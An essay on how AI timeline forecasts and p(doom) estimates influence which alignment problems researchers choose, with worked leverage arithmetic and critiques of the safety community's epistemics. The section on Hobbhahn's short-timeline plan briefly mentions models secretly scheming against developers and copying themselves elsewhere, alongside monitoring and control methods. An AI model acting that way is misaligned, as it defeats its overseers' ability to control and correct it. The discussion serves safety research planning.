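# Short AI timelines as a shared belief and their influence on the choice of alignment research problems

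## AI timelines, estimates of doom and the choice of research problems

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Researchers choose problems partly based on how much time they think they have. Many of them have a rough estimate of when very powerful AI will arrive, which they call an AI timeline, and another of how likely it is to end in catastrophe, which they call p(doom). These estimates spread because researchers read the same forums and often apply to the same funders. A shared belief about timelines could therefore influence what the whole field works on. It might lead researchers to choose work that engineers can use on next year's models, or approaches that are unlikely to succeed and appeal only to people who expect ordinary methods to come too late.

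### What a timeline is

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The estimate is, or should be, a probability distribution that gives the chance of AI reaching that level by each future year, though people tend to quote a single year.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord collects several of these distributions and finds that most have the same lopsided shape, with a peak fairly soon and a tail that lasts decades. In a distribution with this shape, the mode, which is the most likely year, differs from the median, which is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. An 80% interval runs from the year by which the chance reaches 10% to the year by which it reaches 90%.

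Ord's main example comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) with Scott Alexander and others, and who has a reputation for short timelines. Kokotajlo's estimate concerns AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks":

| Summary | Kokotajlo's figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2028 | The chance of arrival by then is only 27% |
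| Median | 2030 | Half the probability lies later, some of it much later |
| 80% interval | 2027 to some time after 2050 | There is still a one in five chance of a date outside it |

A journalist could justifiably report Kokotajlo's distribution as "2028", "2030" or "some time in the next 25 years". Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term, assigning 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

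Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. This forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The 2030 date is for something different, so the gap between the two forecasts is not simply eight years.

### Why "AGI by 2030" means little without a definition

The milestone people name most often is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists eight in current use. One of the less demanding definitions is AI that does most jobs as well as a typical person. Kokotajlo's expert-beating system is much harder to build, and "transformative AI" means AI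 that causes change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

People disagree about whether AGI is still in the future. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the commentator Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, basically met that definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, was among those who disagreed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes an earlier dispute of the same sort, over a 2023 claim that a language model showed "sparks" of AGI. The two sides largely agreed on what the model did but not on whether it counted as "sparks" of AGI.

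Forecasts can also refer to different stages of the same event. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, when it is widely used, and when it visibly affects productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first appearance and economists the effects. So a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

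Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts of AI timelines by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and its combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Another group estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and its combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they are almost 70 years apart. The answers also depended on whether respondents gave years or probabilities. Those who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point for "every task" 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a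 given year put it 34 years away.

A usable timeline therefore specifies a capability and the probability that AI will have it by a given date. For instance, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research estimates a chance of just under 30% that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. The researcher had recently estimated about 15%, and warns that the guesses are unstable.

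### Why p(doom) is a separate belief

p(doom) is a person's probability that AI leads to human extinction or to a permanent loss of human control. It answers the question of how things will go, where a timeline answers the question of when. A line of arithmetic shows how they fit together:

P(catastrophe from AGI that arrives by 2030) = P(AGI by 2030) × P(catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2030)

A researcher with a longer AGI timeline can still estimate a higher risk of catastrophe from AGI this decade. Suppose one researcher thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The combined probability is 1%. If another researcher thinks AGI has only a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 but a 50% chance of then causing a catastrophe, the combined probability is 5%, or five times as high.

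Short timelines and high estimates of doom don't always go together. In *Not all short timelines are created equal* (2026), Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about catastrophe expect AGI very soon but expect it to change the physical world slowly. Cotra adds that the very shortest timelines, of a year or two, often come with a mild definition of AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, but they claim no special knowledge of when it will arrive. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say it could take another ten years or a breakthrough could come tomorrow.

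AI timelines and estimates of doom are distinct but related. If AI comes sooner, there is less time to prepare, so many people who raise their probability that AI will arrive soon also raise their probability of doom if it does.

Estimates of doom are as sensitive to wording as timelines are. Grace and colleagues put each of three versions of a question to different respondents, all about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% when the cause was future AI advances in general, 10% when it was human inability to control advanced AI, and 5% when it was AI advances within the next 100 years. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so it cannot be a more probable cause than AI advances in general, yet its median was higher. A further question, which involved no timeline,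 asked respondents to assume that machines better than people at every task would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad" was 5%.

Outside surveys, people often do not specify what "doom" covers. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts, and most took "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which does not require anyone to die. One of them, Nora Belrose, put the probability of an AI takeover at about 1% and that of a permanent, AI-driven concentration of wealth and power at about 5%. Belrose's p(doom) therefore depends on which of these outcomes the person asking counts as doom.

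### Who shares these estimates, and how they spread

Members of this loose community work at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and in universities. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, or to the rationalist movement, which grew up around the web forum LessWrong and took an early interest in the dangers of AI.

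Those origins still affect where people publish. Two of McLean's interviewees complained that a large part of AI safety research appears only on LessWrong or its technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. Publishing there gets results out quickly, but with less peer review. Sarma and colleagues found that most of the literature on AGI dates is also in blogs, forums and prediction platforms, with little in indexed journals.

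Scenarios reach more people than tables of probabilities do. *AI 2027* describes, year by year, AI progress that ends in misaligned superintelligence. Readers debated it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in April that the group behind it was working on another big scenario and planned to revise its timelines every quarter. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus combine many users' predictions into a continually updated forecast that people can quote without having to defend it.

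Newcomers encounter the estimates early. The training organisation BlueDot Impact includes Toner's essay on shrinking timelines, discussed below, among its recorded course readings. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to reduce AI risk through their work, regularly broadcasts reviews of the latest evidence on when AGI might arrive. McLean began the interviews because so many opinions existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces. A junior researcher who spends a few months working beside a mentor on a fellowship will hear many of these conversations.

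Cotra built one of the most influential AI timeline forecasts, the 2020 "biological anchors" model, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It estimates when developers will have enough computing power to match a benchmark such as the human brain. When a funder commissions a forecast and also pays for alignment research, the forecast can influence researchers' choice of problems fairly directly, whether or not they believe it.

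McLean found the field more divided on many important questions than an outsider might infer. Its belief in short timelines is also not widely shared outside it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum described someone asking a room of computational physicists in early 2025 whether AI could soon do their jobs. They laughed, and one said "not in our lifetimes".

### How "short" came to mean a few years

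Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, traced how expectations changed in *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short* (2025). Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people with short timelines thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years, while people with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30. Toner recalls a 2016 post in which the author took 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

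"Short" and "long" have since come to mean fewer years, and a twenty-year timeline, once considered short, now counts as long. Ord's example of a short timeline is that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in early 2025 expected AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Ord's example of a long one is that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

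So an argument about what "short timelines" imply may hold in one decade but not in another. When the phrase meant about 15 years, the advice was to start early on things that take a long time, such as safety research or international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build. People can easily finish a doctorate or found a new research field in 15 years, but they would struggle to do either in three.

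The mood also swings over shorter periods. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours recalls that people were gloomy about AI progress in October 2025, and that the mood had completely reversed two months later, after new coding agents came out. He thinks such swings have been "somewhat independent" of the technical facts since 2021. If he is right, a researcher who follows the mood could change plans twice in a year for reasons partly unrelated to the technical facts.

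### Three kinds of work

Near-term-applicable work is research that people can use on existing or imminent AI systems within about two years. One example is black-box evaluation, in which researchers test a model for dangerous behaviour without looking at its internal workings.

Foundational research seeks basic understanding and may take five years or more to be useful. Richard Ngo, one of McLean's interviewees, declined to say exactly how such work would prevent a disaster. His reason was that it is "almost axiomatic that understanding things helps", often in ways nobody can predict.

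Research can be speculative because it concerns systems or dangers that nobody has yet observed, or because it has a small chance of a very large payoff. Theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did the first kind when they studied idealised mathematical agents long before there were capable models to experiment on. Several people in McLean's interviews saw mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network, as the second kind, because the networks might contain no structure a person could understand. It was still the most popular research direction in the interviews, with six people in favour and two against.

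In one of those interviews, Cotra compared the two approaches and thought that black-box evaluations could provide up to 85% of what was needed. Interpretability might in principle provide all of it after some breakthroughs, Cotra said, "but I don't think we necessarily have the time". Cotra was choosing between two research programmes based on a timeline and a judgement about how tractable each approach was.

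Short timelines may not always favour quick, practical research. Someone who expects AGI in three years and thinks current methods will fail has a reason to gamble on an idea that is unlikely to succeed but would be enough if it did. Someone with the same timeline but a lower p(doom), who thinks current methods nearly suffice, has a reason to refine them.

The common contrast between "near-term" and "long-term" research blurs all this. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how writers on AI ethics and society used the two terms and found four distinctions mixed together:

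- capabilities, or whether the work concerns present systems or far more advanced ones
- impacts, or whether the effects on society are immediate or distant
- certainty, or how well people understand the problem and how speculative it is
- extremity, or whether the work gives priority to harms on a very large scale

Each of the four distinctions is a matter of degree, and a project can sit at the "near" end of one and the "long" end of another. A biased algorithm in use today might entrench inequality for generations. A test for deceptive behaviour in a current model uses a present system to study a harm that is uncertain and extreme. None of the four covers when the research itself becomes usable, which is what "near-term-applicable" refers to.

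Prunkl and Whittlestone describe a dispute that went wrong in this way. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against treating superhuman AI as an existential threat, and cited a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticizing, had never assumed superhuman AI was coming soon. The real disagreement was about whether work on the problem was important and feasible now.

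### Two questions

Prunkl and Whittlestone think beliefs about the pace of AI progress partly explain why priorities differ, along with moral views and doubts about whether anyone can usefully study systems that do not exist yet. But a change in research that follows a change in timelines may have another cause. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, told McLean that experimental work had become far more attractive than it was three or four years earlier because there were now capable models to experiment on. Those same models also shortened many people's timelines, so the field might have moved towards experiments even if nobody in it had estimated when advanced AI would arrive.

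Whether such a change is justified depends partly on how good the estimates are and partly on leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a given date, regardless of how probable that date is. Ord worries that people already working on AI risk have gone from hedging against an early arrival to betting on one. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to *Broad timelines* argues that most people should still focus on short timelines, because effort has more leverage there. Both sides could agree on how much forecasts have changed the field and still disagree about whether it should have changed.

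## The case that short timelines should change what researchers work on

A research project can only make AI safer if it is ready in time. The argument that short timelines should redirect alignment research starts from this premise and adds two others: there is a substantial chance that AGI will come soon, and work aimed at an early arrival does more good than work aimed at a late one. Someone can accept the argument without being confident that AGI will come soon.

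The argument is older than the current forecasts. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argued that safety research on current machine learning methods is more likely to be useful if timelines are short. At the time, the Metaculus forecast was a 50% chance of AGI by 2041.

### Valuing a project by when it will be ready

Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, notes that people have spent much more time asking which timelines are likely than asking in which ones they could have the most impact. A researcher needs both answers to compare two projects. The value of a project is the sum, over every possible arrival date, of:

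P(AGI arrives then) × P(the project is finished and adopted by then) × leverage of the work in that case

"Adopted" matters because a finished paper protects nobody until a developer uses it.

Suppose a researcher thinks AGI has a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. They could build a monitor that flags dangerous behaviour in AI agents, ready in 2028, or develop a theory of how neural networks represent goals, ready in 2033. For simplicity, this example ignores the chance that AGI arrives before 2028 and assumes that developers adopt both projects on time.

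The monitor is ready whenever AGI arrives, but the theory is ready only if AGI arrives after 2033, which is half the cases. If leverage is the same at every date, the theory therefore has to be worth twice as much as the monitor to be an equally good choice.

Now suppose work matters twice as much if AGI arrives by 2030. The monitor scores 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25, and the theory still scores 0.5, so the theory has to be worth 2.5 times as much as the monitor to match it. If developers are also less likely to adopt the theory, say 50% against 90% for the monitor, it has to be worth 4.5 times as much.

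These penalties are real but not enormous. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord agrees that short-timeline work is more concrete and more neglected, but he thinks a slow project with 10 or 100 times the impact can easily make up for the risk of being late.

### How much depends on leverage

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gives the most detailed defence of short-timeline work in a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*. Greenblatt agrees with Ord that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates, but thinks most people should still focus on the early ones. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He thinks the arguments for these numbers are good, though he grants that they aren't clear-cut and that experts disagree.

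High probabilities alone would not be enough, because a lot of what matters could still happen later. tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, suggests asking when people will make the most important decisions about AI, instead of when AI will reach some capability. Greenblatt, in conversation with tlevin, endorsed a rough answer that is noticeably later than his capability forecasts. He put only 15% of the important decisions before 2029. tlevin then multiplied each period by a guess about leverage and rescaled the results to add up to 100%:

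| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The weighting makes the least important period the most important. It also reverses the decision in tlevin's example of whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make someone 40% more effective in each later year. The degree is worthwhile only on the unweighted shares, because under the weighting the student would be away during the years when help counts most.

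But almost all of this comes from the multipliers, which tlevin says may be totally wrong. They are crudely adapted from an internal 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question. With multipliers of 1.5 and two thirds instead of 3 and one third, the period before 2029 gets 24% of the weight and the period after 2036 gets 28%. So anyone using leverage to justify a large change in research needs good reasons to think the differences in leverage are large.

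### Why effort might do more good if AGI comes early

The most common reason to prioritize short timelines is that they are neglected. If AGI arrives in 2028, the world will have to rely on whatever a small field has done by then. If it arrives in 2040, many more researchers will probably have joined, and governments will have had time to react. Delaney adds that few people currently take a very early arrival seriously, which gives those who do unusual influence.

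This is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each doubling of total effort removes the same amount of risk, an extra person-year is worth four times as much in a field that has done 1,000 person-years of research as in one that has done 4,000. If risk instead falls in proportion to effort, the extra person-year is worth the same in both. Any specific multiplier is a guess. McAleese also guessed, after considering diminishing returns, the growth of the field and the changing difficulty of the research, that together they would make progress roughly linear, with risk falling by about one percentage point per year.

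Neglectedness also depends on what other researchers are doing. Most of the world may be ignoring the possibility of AGI by 2030 while most alignment researchers are already working on it. Delaney wants someone to analyse how much of the safety community's effort goes towards each timeline. tlevin isn't sure that the field's current allocation differs much from the one in the last column of the table. If the two are close, a researcher could accept every number in the table and still have no reason to change what they work on.

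Another reason is that researchers can predict more about AGI if it arrives soon. Someone preparing for AGI in 2028 can make a decent guess at which companies will build it, which techniques they will use and which politicians will be in office, while someone preparing for 2040 may be studying the wrong kind of system. Greenblatt also expects people to think more clearly about things that are close and concrete.

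This seems to me-too obvious to dispute for experimental work, which needs a particular kind of model to experiment on.

The case is weaker for theoretical research. McAleese notes that some alignment research doesn't depend on the system's architecture, and such research loses less of its value if the technology changes.

Safety research may become more relevant as AGI gets closer, and AI tools may make it faster, but the prospect of better tools may not be enough reason to put work off now. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI developer that will pause once to do safety research and has to decide when. Waiting helps only if stronger AI models make the research more productive and the knowledge gained early would have faded. In one scenario with a 12-month pause, the best starting date stayed the same even when the yield of safety research tripled over the period.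 This is only indirect evidence about what researchers should do, since a company timing a pause faces a different decision from a researcher planning a career.

### Whether quick work keeps its value

Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to long ones, and thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer less well to short ones. Delaney similarly argues that people who plan for early AGI have time to change course if it arrives later than expected, whereas someone who planned for 2045 and learns in 2028 that AGI is a year away has very little time.

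In the example above, the monitor kept its full value even if AGI arrived decades after 2028. That is a generous assumption. The table gives the number of times more valuable the theory has to be than the monitor if the monitor loses some of its value after 2033:

| Value the monitor keeps after 2033 | Equal leverage at all dates | Double leverage by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2 | 2.5 |
| Half | 1.5 | 2 |
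| None | 1 | 1.5 |

If the monitor is useless after 2033 and leverage is equal, the two projects are equally valuable, because each helps in half the cases. The argument therefore depends on transfer as much as on the doubling of leverage.

Quick work probably varies a lot in how well it transfers. A monitor trained to catch one model's bad behavior may be obsolete within a year, but its builders will have learned how to build the next one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) similarly notes that short-timeline work builds a research community that could later turn to other problems. Sarma and colleagues list safety research and evaluation capacity at AI companies among the investments that are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They contrast these with policies that make sense only on a particular timeline, such as aggressive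 near-term safety requirements.

Delaney admits an exception to the claim that switching from short-timeline plans to long-timeline plans is easier than the reverse. Some things, such as building a community, have to happen in sequence, and nobody can rush them at the end. A field that spends five years on quick projects can't later make up the slow growth it missed.

On balance, Delaney thinks the reasons for focusing on early dates are a bit stronger than the reasons for focusing on late ones, and he suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline. For the researcher in the example, that is late 2030, about two and a half years before the median. He also thinks people with identical forecasts should specialise, with staff at leading AI companies concentrating on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones.

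### What a short-timeline plan contains

A researcher who accepts the argument still has to choose a project. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, complained in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) that there were too few detailed public plans for short timelines. His median forecast was that AI would be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. He argued that even people with longer timelines should consider this plausible, with a probability above roughly 10%, and that it therefore needed a plan.

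Hobbhahn imagined a company that believes it will build AGI by 2027 and is willing to carry out his plan, but will accept a delay of no more than three months. He assumed that alignment researchers would make no major breakthroughs and that nobody would stop racing. Under those constraints, his top priorities were:

- keeping models that reason in text people can read, and making sure the text reflects the real reasons for what the model does
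- monitoring that reasoning, the model's actions and its internal activity for signs of bad behaviour
- developing "control" methods, which aim to get useful work out of a model safely even if it is secretly working against its developers
- understanding that kind of secret disloyalty, known as scheming, much better
- testing models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies
- stopping anyone from stealing the models, and the models from copying themselves elsewhere

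Most of this work could be applied in the near term. Some of the monitors, for instance, would be linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. A company could run thousands of them with almost no extra computation. Hobbhahn thought nobody had tried very hard to make them work, which would take good training data and a lot of tuning to avoid false alarms.

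Hobbhahn put interpretability and other fundamental research in a lower tier. He wanted it to continue, but wrote that with so little time "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet". His plan leaves much of that research to AI. Once developers have a human-level system they can trust enough, they would use it to do perhaps a century's worth of safety research in under a year. If that works, a theory that people would have finished in 2033 loses even more of its value, since AI might produce it first. But the plan fails if the AI isn't trustworthy.

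The plan also shows the advantage of foreseeing the technology. It relies heavily on models that reason in readable text, as the leading ones did in January 2025. One commenter predicted that models reasoning in internal numbers instead of words would eventually perform much better, but perhaps not within Hobbhahn's time frame. A plan for 2040 could not rely as heavily on readable reasoning.

Other commenters accepted the short timeline but disagreed about what followed from it. One noted that Hobbhahn had assumed governments would not react in time, and that a plan centred on government oversight would involve very different work. Another objected to his claim that catastrophe was very likely without every item in the top tier. This commenter thought readable reasoning plus monitoring would very likely be enough to keep the first AI that speeds up alignment research from scheming successfully.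 Hobbhahn conceded he should have said that leaving an item out meant taking more risk than he found acceptable. The disagreement was therefore partly about how likely things are to go wrong, which people can judge differently even if they share a timeline.

### When higher risk means more leverage

Greenblatt's last reason for focusing on early dates is that they are more dangerous, and he thinks effort on most interventions does more good in more dangerous situations. He notes that this depends on his views about risk.

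Someone with a fairly low p(doom) might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if AGI arrives by 2030, 5% if it arrives between 2030 and 2033, and 2% if it arrives later. With the arrival dates in the example, the overall chance of catastrophe is 7.25%, and more than two thirds of it comes from AGI arriving by 2030. If this person mainly wants to prevent catastrophe, they should therefore focus on the scenario where AGI arrives by 2030. Delaney calls this the "firefighting" argument.

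This argument works less well for someone who thinks that AI arriving early means almost certain doom. A common model of how effort affects survival is the S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat when survival is very unlikely, steep in the middle, and nearly flat again when survival is almost assured. On this model, a little extra effort achieves most when the outcome could go either way.

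The curve is a straight line if survival is measured in log-odds. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding one unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Yudkowsky used this model in his 2022 post on "death with dignity". In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish sums up the post as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, that people should respond by maximising the log-odds of survival, and that the way to do this is to try to die with dignity. Ladish doubts the last claim and finds the phrase "die with dignity" depressing and demotivating.

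On the logistic curve, a small gain in log-odds raises the chance of survival, p, in proportion to p × (1 − p). If survival is 60% likely with early AGI and 90% likely with late AGI, the same effort does about 2.7 times as much good in the early case, as Greenblatt would expect. If survival is 5% likely with early AGI and 30% likely with late AGI, the effort does over four times as much good in the late case. A very pessimistic researcher may therefore have more leverage on long timelines. Delaney gives this as one of his reasons for acting on later dates and calls it "playing to your outs", a card-game phrase for playing as though you will draw one of the few cards that can still win.

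### Why a high p(doom) can favour long shots

The logistic curve also affects how much risk a researcher should take with a project. Suppose a safe project would certainly add one unit of log-odds, and a risky one has an even chance of adding two units or nothing. Both add one unit on average. A third project is a long shot, with a one in ten chance of adding five units, so it adds only half a unit on average. The table gives the chance of survival after each:

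| Chance of survival at the start | Safe project | Even chance of two units | One in ten chance of five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 16.5% | 13.4% |
| 27% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 94.3% | 91.0% |

Starting from 5%, one unit of progress reaches only 12.5%, still on the flat part of the curve, while two units reach 28%. The even gamble therefore gains 11.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for the safe project. The long shot also beats the safe project. Starting from 90%, the first unit removes most of the remaining risk and a second adds little, so the safe project wins easily. The safe project and the even gamble tie at a starting point of about 27%.

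This is the best case for speculative research with a small chance of a very large payoff.

The result depends on the goal being to maximise the chance of survival. Someone who instead maximised the average log-odds would be indifferent between the safe project and the even gamble, and would reject the long shot.

Whether a gamble is better than a safe project also depends on the size of the possible payoff. One researcher is unlikely to add a whole unit of log-odds. Suppose a safe project adds a hundredth of a unit, and a gamble has an even chance of adding two hundredths or nothing. Starting from a 5% chance of success, the gamble's average gain in probability is less than half of one percent larger than the safe project's, because the curve is almost straight over such a small range. A one in a thousand chance of adding five units is still better than a sure hundredth of a unit, since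 it raises the probability of success by an average of 0.08 percentage points instead of 0.05. So a pessimist has a reason to work on ideas that might transform the situation, but hardly any reason to prefer a risky small contribution to a reliable one.

Researchers also have to estimate the gamble's odds of success correctly. Starting from a 5% chance of survival, the two-unit gamble beats the safe project only if it has at least a 33% chance of working. A researcher who puts that chance at 50% when it's really 20% would choose the gamble and end up with a 9.6% chance of survival instead of 12.5%. Yudkowsky thought that people usually overestimate such odds. In the same post he warned against schemes that people justify by saying everyone is doomed unless they work, because such schemes are often harmful and take resources away from more realistic efforts. The table leaves out that harm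 because it assumes that a failed gamble has no effect.

Two researchers with the same p(doom) can also have good reasons to make opposite choices, depending on why their p(doom) is high. One might give survival a 5% chance because alignment looks very hard but not quite hopeless. Another might reach the same 5% by thinking there is a 90% chance that the problem is impossible and a 10% chance that it is moderately difficult, with a 50% chance of survival in that case. For the second researcher, effort only makes a difference if the problem is moderately difficult, and when survival starts at 50%, the safe project helps more. It raises the overall chance of survival to 7.3%, compared with 6.9% for the even gamble.

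### The same timeline, opposite projects

The example of the monitor and the theory can be extended to combine timelines with p(doom). Suppose the monitor would be ready in 2028 and would certainly raise the log-odds of survival by one unit. The theory would be ready in 2033, has an even chance of adding three units or nothing, and comes too late in half the cases. Two researchers agree on these figures and on when AGI will arrive, but one puts the initial chance of survival at 5% and the other at 90%, whatever the arrival date.

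For the pessimist, the monitor raises the chance of survival by 7.5 percentage points and the theory raises it by 11.6, even though the theory is useless half the time. For the optimist, the monitor adds 6.1 points and the theory 2.4. The short timeline weakens the case for the theory for both of them, but the pessimist's high p(doom) strengthens it by more.

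## The case that the community's beliefs outrun its evidence

The calculations in the case for short-timeline work all start from someone's probability that AGI will arrive soon. Critics of the alignment community think these probabilities rest on too little evidence to guide a research field. On this view, many researchers expect AGI soon largely because the people around them do, and their agreement makes the forecasts look better supported than they are.

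A wrong probability can lead a researcher to choose the wrong project. With equal leverage, the theory had to be worth twice as much as the monitor because AGI had a 50% chance of arriving first. If the chance is really 10%, the theory only has to be worth about 1.1 times as much. A researcher who adopted the 50% estimate from colleagues might abandon the better project.

Critics can argue that the community's beliefs outrun its evidence without claiming that AGI is far away, because a forecast of AGI by 2030 could prove correct and still have been poorly supported. Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards earlier forecasts is real and consistent, but they call the methods behind the forecasts immature. Forecasters lack resolved predictions to check their calibration against, robust benchmarks for measuring progress, and models that have held up against serious attempts to find their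 flaws.

### How the community produces its beliefs

The main outside study of the community is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton published in the online journal First Monday. They examine how the community forms and sustains itself, and call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They think it grew out of overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future. Critics still use this description, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds that overlapping funding networks hold the group together.

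Ahmed explained the study's origins to Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into AI safety through a foundation, the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed had been running into the AI safety community for years as a graduate student at Berkeley, where it was tight-knit but not mainstream, and wanted to see how the money would affect it. Some recipients were computer science professors who used a grant to get out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as ordinary research money.

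The team studied four places where the community recruits people and produces claims, which Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, listed in its notice for a talk by Ahmed:

- web forums and career advice
- AI forecasting
- AI safety research papers
- prize competitions

Career advice has the most direct connection to problem selection. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that 80,000 Hours judged problems by how important, tractable and neglected they were, and presented AI safety as doing well on all three. Ahmed thinks the field stopped being neglected once funding arrived. Forecasts can influence the choice of problem less directly, by giving people a deadline to plan around. Prizes can influence it more directly than forecasts, since whoever pays for a prize also picks the question.

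The study shows how a belief discussed on a forum could come to shape a research agenda, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. It describes a community without counting projects by topic or comparing researchers with short and long timelines. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so they can't say whether AI safety is more insular than AI ethics or academic economics, for example. A separate project by the same team came closer to addressing how people choose problems by asking those who work on alignment what they do every day and how they know they are making progress.

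Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the community's research and policy proposals have "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions". Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) quote that line in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and offer some related evidence. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most left values undefined and used people's preferences as a stand-in. However, they drew these papers from work that cites four famous papers, most of them about training models on human feedback, so they were likely to find many that relied on preferences.

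Even if the field has converged on training models with human feedback, short timelines may not be the reason. Companies like the method because it makes chatbots more useful, and Smart and colleagues themselves quote a complaint that alignment work often turns into "product development in disguise".

A pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) also gives some evidence about how carefully the field checks its claims. None of the ten alignment papers it coded cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team test of its main claim. With a sample this small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The pilot also had no comparison group from the rest of machine learning, and a new paper cannot cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations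 in some substance, so these researchers were at least open about being unsure.

### Urgency that feeds itself

Ahmed has since put more weight on urgency. The show notes for a later interview, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describe a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". The phrase is the hosts' summary, but Ahmed made a similar point to Overthink, saying that people post research on web forums without peer review and others build on it very quickly because they feel the matter is so urgent.

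Belief in short timelines could reinforce itself without any new evidence about when AGI will arrive. A researcher who expects AGI in three years might skip peer review and post a result on a forum. Other researchers, in the same hurry, start follow-up projects before anyone has checked it. A newcomer sees dozens of capable people rushing to work on the problem and reasonably concludes that it must be urgent.

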